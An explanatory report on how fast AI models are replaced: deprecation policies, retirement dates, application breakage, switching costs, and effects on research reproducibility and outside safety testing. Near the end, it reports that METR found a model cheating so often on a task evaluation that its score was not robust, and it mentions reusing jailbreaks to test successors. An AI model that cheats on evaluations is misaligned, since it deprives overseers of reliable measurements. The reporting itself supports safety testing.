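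On the ECI, which measures pace directly, Epoch AI puts the rise at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data going back to 2021, found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year around April 2024. Progress therefore roughly doubled in speed, while the median lead has stayed at about seven weeks since early 2024. Larger advances on the Artificial Analysis index come more slowly, with a median gap of about three and a half months between gains of three points or more, according to Tunguz.

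Releases have become much more frequent. According to Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026), the major labs released a frontier model every 29 days in 2024, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in 2026. Seven weeks therefore contained fewer than two such releases in 2024 and about six in 2026. Most of the additional models didn't take the lead, but each gave customers another reason to reconsider their choice. New kinds of product, such as the decision model Jev, do the same.

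Falling prices alone could produce a half-life of about six weeks. Tunguz reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a team that switches whenever it can save a quarter of its bill without losing performance will switch every six and a half weeks. Falling prices are also progress, but they can continue even if the best model stops improving.

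How easily customers can switch models affects turnover, even when the available models are the same. Gateway customers and the companies that Datadog monitors chose from largely the same models, yet GPT-4o was still the most common model in Datadog's records after almost two years. If turnover measured the pace of AI progress, it should have been similar in both groups.

Fast turnover shows that customers often find a model they prefer and expect the gain to be worth the effort of switching. To find out why they prefer it, Vercel could compare the ECI and price of the old and new models each time a team switches. A switch to a more capable model at the same price or higher would suggest that the reason was capability, and a switch to an equal or weaker model at a lower price would suggest that it was price. Both kinds of switch were probably common in July, when a quarter of large teams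 cut what they paid per token by more than 30% and another quarter paid at least 20% more.

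## How to plan work on models that are soon replaced

A team that builds software can keep using an old model that works well enough until the provider retires it. Vercel's half-life measures how soon customers switch models, which is mostly their own choice, so a team can't use it to predict how long a model will stay available. For researchers and outside safety testers, the problem is that their results describe one particular model. Those results become less useful once few people use that model, and they are harder to check after it becomes unavailable.

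### Notice periods and retirement dates

Providers announce retirements in advance and call the announcement a deprecation. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants and image models, but may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest possible retirement dates, and Google confirms the exact dates later.

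The Google dates below come from Google's release notes and, for November and December, from the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Each is the day Google starts sending requests for the old model to a newer one.

| Model | Announcement | Retirement | Notice | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 32 months |
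| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | 9 weeks |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models all last more than a year, so a team that adopts one at launch has far longer than six weeks. Google's newest models last eight or nine weeks, which is close to the half-life Vercel reported. Google may have forced some of the moves in Vercel's October data, though that depends on how Vercel records redirected requests.

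Anthropic also sets an earliest retirement date for each new model, usually one year after release. These dates have been good guides so far. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed them for Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Anthropic retired all five between zero and 62 days after the listed dates. The date for Opus 5.5 is 22 September 2027. The date for Haiku 4.5, which is still popular, passed on 15 October, but Anthropic had not announced its retirement by 3 December. Since Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, the model should last until at least February.

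Teams shouldn't treat a notice policy as a guarantee. OpenAI promises six months' notice but gave only three for GPT-4o, which was still widely used in March. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list includes no reason for this case. Google wrote on 18 September that it would serve its 2.5 models "until further notice", then announced six weeks later that it would retire two of them. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, customers had to switch at once. A team that can't tolerate an outage needs a second model that it has already tested.

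Customers don't always seem to check these dates. Use of GPT-5 Nano surged on the gateway in July, a month after OpenAI announced it would shut the model down in December.

### What happened to applications at retirement

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 involved a model or service that the provider had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 changes and judged only 62% to be real moves, so Kim weighted the results to correct for false matches.

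About 18% of the real moves came before the shutdown and 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%) came after it. Only 27% of the late moves came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months.

The checkers classed 40% of the real late moves as repairs to a failing application, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. The late repairs made up about a third of all real moves. Projects that broke and were then abandoned are missing from the study because they contain no fix to count. The study also covers only public code, and companies with paying customers may plan better.

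In about 8% of the real moves, the application hid the error from its users, which made the failure hard to notice. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Most moves needed little new code. The median change added 14 lines, deleted 6 and touched two files, but the amount depended on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Median lines added | Median files changed |
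|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 6 | 2 |
| Lets the model use tools | 63 | 5 |
| Searches documents for the model | 155 | 7 |
| Uses a model trained further on its own data | 693 | 14 |

The last type costs the most because the specially trained version disappears along with the model it was built from.

Longer notice seems to reduce late moves. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by a little over 60%. The best result was for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building assistants, where only 13% of moves were late after a year's notice. But leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may also have encouraged people to plan. Long notice did not always prevent late moves. GPT-4's vision preview had six months' notice, and 97% of the moves away from it were late. The comparison covers only 13 retirements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

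Changes were late about as often in projects that already used a gateway or similar layer (70%) as in projects without one (72%), though only about 3% of the changes were in projects that used one. A team can avoid late changes with an automatic check. OpenAI's list of models includes a shutdown date for each model that has one, so a program can read the list every day and raise an alarm.

Teams that are forced to move are also more likely to stay with their provider than teams that move by choice. Only 8% of the forced moves that named a destination went to another provider, compared with six in ten moves in Clubic's account of Vercel's data. Gateway customers are readier to switch, but another likely reason is that a team with a broken application takes the successor its provider recommends, while a team that moves by choice has time to compare models.

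### Fixed versions and changing names

A request has to name a model, and a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one fixed version. A team that uses a dated name keeps getting the same model after newer ones come out. Once the provider retires that model, requests for it fail.

Model names that end in "latest" can be redirected to newer models. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Applications that used this name changed models without any edit to their code.

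Model names without a date confuse developers because they look as if they might outlast the dated version. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would remain after the dated version shut down. It won't. OpenAI will retire both names on 11 December, according to its list. Anthropic likewise retires claude-opus-4-5 together with its dated version.

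Google can redirect even a request for a specific model to a different one. An application that requests gemini-3.7-flash has received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October. This avoids an outage, but the team may not notice the change. The cost can change too. Google will charge the same rates for Gemini 4 Carbon as for Argon, but warns that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks. The redirect from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash also brings changes that can break existing code. On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

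For a product in daily use, a fixed model version is usually the better choice, as long as someone tracks its retirement date. A model name that the provider points to newer versions over time suits experiments and internal tools, where an unexpected answer does little harm.

### Testing a replacement

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch. Few projects in Kim's study seem to have done anything like this. Only 4.5% of the messages attached to the changes mentioned a test suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of test code.

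A team should test each new model on the team's own tasks, including difficult ones and those where mistakes have serious consequences, and compare the results with the old model's task by task. If the old model passes 90 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 92, the new model may have fixed eight failures and introduced six others, which could include the task that matters most to customers.

The test also has to cover the settings the application sends. The newest version of Anthropic's interface returns an error if an application sends temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Google has deprecated the same setting. The team should measure cost per completed task, since a model with the same price per token can use more tokens. It should also check what the application does when a request fails, a check that would have caught the Golden Retriever problem.

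### A hypothetical switching decision

Suppose that moving to a new model costs a team 40 hours, mostly for testing, and then saves it 10 hours a week. The move pays for itself in four weeks. If the team moves again after six weeks, it has saved 60 hours for a net gain of 20. In general,

net gain = hours saved per week × weeks until the next move − hours spent on the move

If the new model saves only 5 hours a week, the team would need eight weeks to recover the 40 hours it spent switching. If it switches again after six weeks, it ends up 10 hours behind. To break even in six weeks, it would have to save about 6.7 hours a week (40/6).

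| Hours saved per week | Weeks to pay back | Net gain after 6 weeks | Net gain after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 hours | 220 hours |
| 5 | 8 | −10 hours | 90 hours |

The last column is for a team that keeps the model for half a year. A team can keep a model longer than the six weeks in Vercel's figure, and if it does, even a modest improvement can be worth switching for.

Skipping a release is better when a larger improvement is coming soon. Suppose model A comes out today and saves 5 hours a week compared with the team's current model, and model B comes out in six weeks and saves 10. Each switch takes 40 hours, and the team is planning for the next 18 weeks.

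- If the team adopts both, it saves 30 hours with A and 120 with B, and spends 80. The net gain is 70 hours.
- If it skips A and adopts B, it saves 120 hours and spends 40, for a net gain of 80.
- If it adopts A and keeps it, it saves 90 hours and spends 40, for a net gain of 50.

Skipping A saves 10 hours, because adopting A takes 40 hours and would save only 30 before B arrives. If skipping A made the move to B harder, so that it took 50 hours, the first two plans would tie. The team also has to guess when B will arrive and how good it will be, because it seldom knows either six weeks ahead.

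Even trying new models takes time. A frontier model comes out about every eight days, so testing each one for four hours takes 3.5 hours a week, more than a third of the 10 hours that a good move saves. A quarterly review would average about 20 minutes a week.

A retirement date changes the calculation because the team has to move anyway. A team that uses GPT-4o in December 2026 has to leave by 14 January, so waiting won't save it the 40 hours of work that moving takes. It should choose the replacement it expects to keep longest, and move early enough to test it.

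### Researchers

Other researchers can't repeat a study exactly if its model is gone. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this affects medical research. They used GPT-4o to find the models named in the abstracts of 61,077 papers, and checked 50 of the results by hand. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers from 2022 to March 2026.

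In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper came out or less than two years after. In 256 mentions, or 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. Where a retirement date existed, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days and the mean was 546, about a year and a half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the worst cases: a third of its 172 papers came out after Anthropic had retired it.

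The 41.6% figure is already out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as active, with no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that it will retire both on 14 January 2027. About 1,400 of the papers used one of these models. If all of those papers appeared less than two years before that date, the share rises to 58%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of them came out in 2024. OpenAI is also retiring the version of GPT-4o that the researchers used to read the abstracts, although they used it through Microsoft, where the date may differ.

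A finding can still be correct after the model is retired. Other researchers can test whether it holds for a newer model, which is often what doctors want to know. But if the new result differs, nobody can rerun the study on the old model to find out whether the model or the method caused the difference.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, with a copy of the model stored alongside the paper. Researchers can then still use the model if its provider withdraws it, but to repeat the work they also need the prompts, the settings and the software that ran the model. Only 12.2% of the mentions were of open-weight models, so following this advice would mean a large change in practice.

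An open-weight model is a poor substitute when the study is about a commercial product. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff can rely on GPT-5 learns little from a test of Llama. Wolfrath and colleagues cite open-weight models that match commercial ones on some medical tasks, such as summarizing evidence, but a researcher would have to show that they match on each new task. A reasonable compromise is to run the study on both kinds of model, record the exact version and date, and publish every answer the commercial model gave. Others could then check the scoring after the commercial model is withdrawn, and repeat the open-weight half in full.

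Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. Until it does, the "not sooner than" date is the one to plan around. A study of Opus 5.5 that began at launch, took six months and spent another six in review would appear just as Anthropic's guarantee of access ended.

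### Outside safety testers

Outside testers often get less time than their work needs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most tests of systemic risks, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compared these standards with the access that developers had disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model to collect the quotations and checked some of them.

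The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its US counterpart, CAISI, had a week. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. In April, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 for biological risks in eight days. Many developers don't disclose how long testers had access, so these cases may not be typical.

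Some testers get no early access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's September launch, although comparable US organizations had received it.

More time doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from 11 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to more than 270 hours, if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It also wrote that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing can't provide.

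When testers get early access, their results can appear before a model loses any users. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its Opus 5.5 evaluation to 22 September, the day the model launched. The UK institute published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

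The half-life matters more for slower studies and for testers who start at launch. The table applies the decay formula to a model whose use peaks four weeks after release, under both interpretations of Vercel's six-week figure.

| Results appear after release | Use left if it halves every six weeks from the peak | Use left if it halves by six weeks from release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 100% | 100% |
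| 8 weeks | 63% | 25% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 6% |
| 26 weeks | 8% | Less than 0.1% |

A tester who starts at launch and takes 20 business days finishes at about the time the model's use peaks. If writing and review take another four weeks, the report appears when use has fallen to between a quarter and two-thirds of its peak. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the report would have appeared on the day Google replaced the model.

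These percentages probably understate how useful late results are, because some companies keep a model for years. A flaw in GPT-4o was still worth reporting in 2026.

Findings can also carry over to a model's successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from earlier testing periods. Astra refused most of the attacks in a set designed to beat older GPT models. The old attacks were therefore useful for testing the new model, but the old success rates would have been misleading. Testers can make their work last longer by publishing tests that others can rerun and by repeating the most serious ones on each successor.

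Findings about the developer can outlast any one model. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also covered OpenAI's monitoring of its internal systems. METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and ran a second such assessment from August to October.

Publishing in stages also helps. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 30 countries, had added shorter updates between its annual editions. A tester could likewise publish results from quick checks at launch and from slower experiments later, noting which model versions each result covers.
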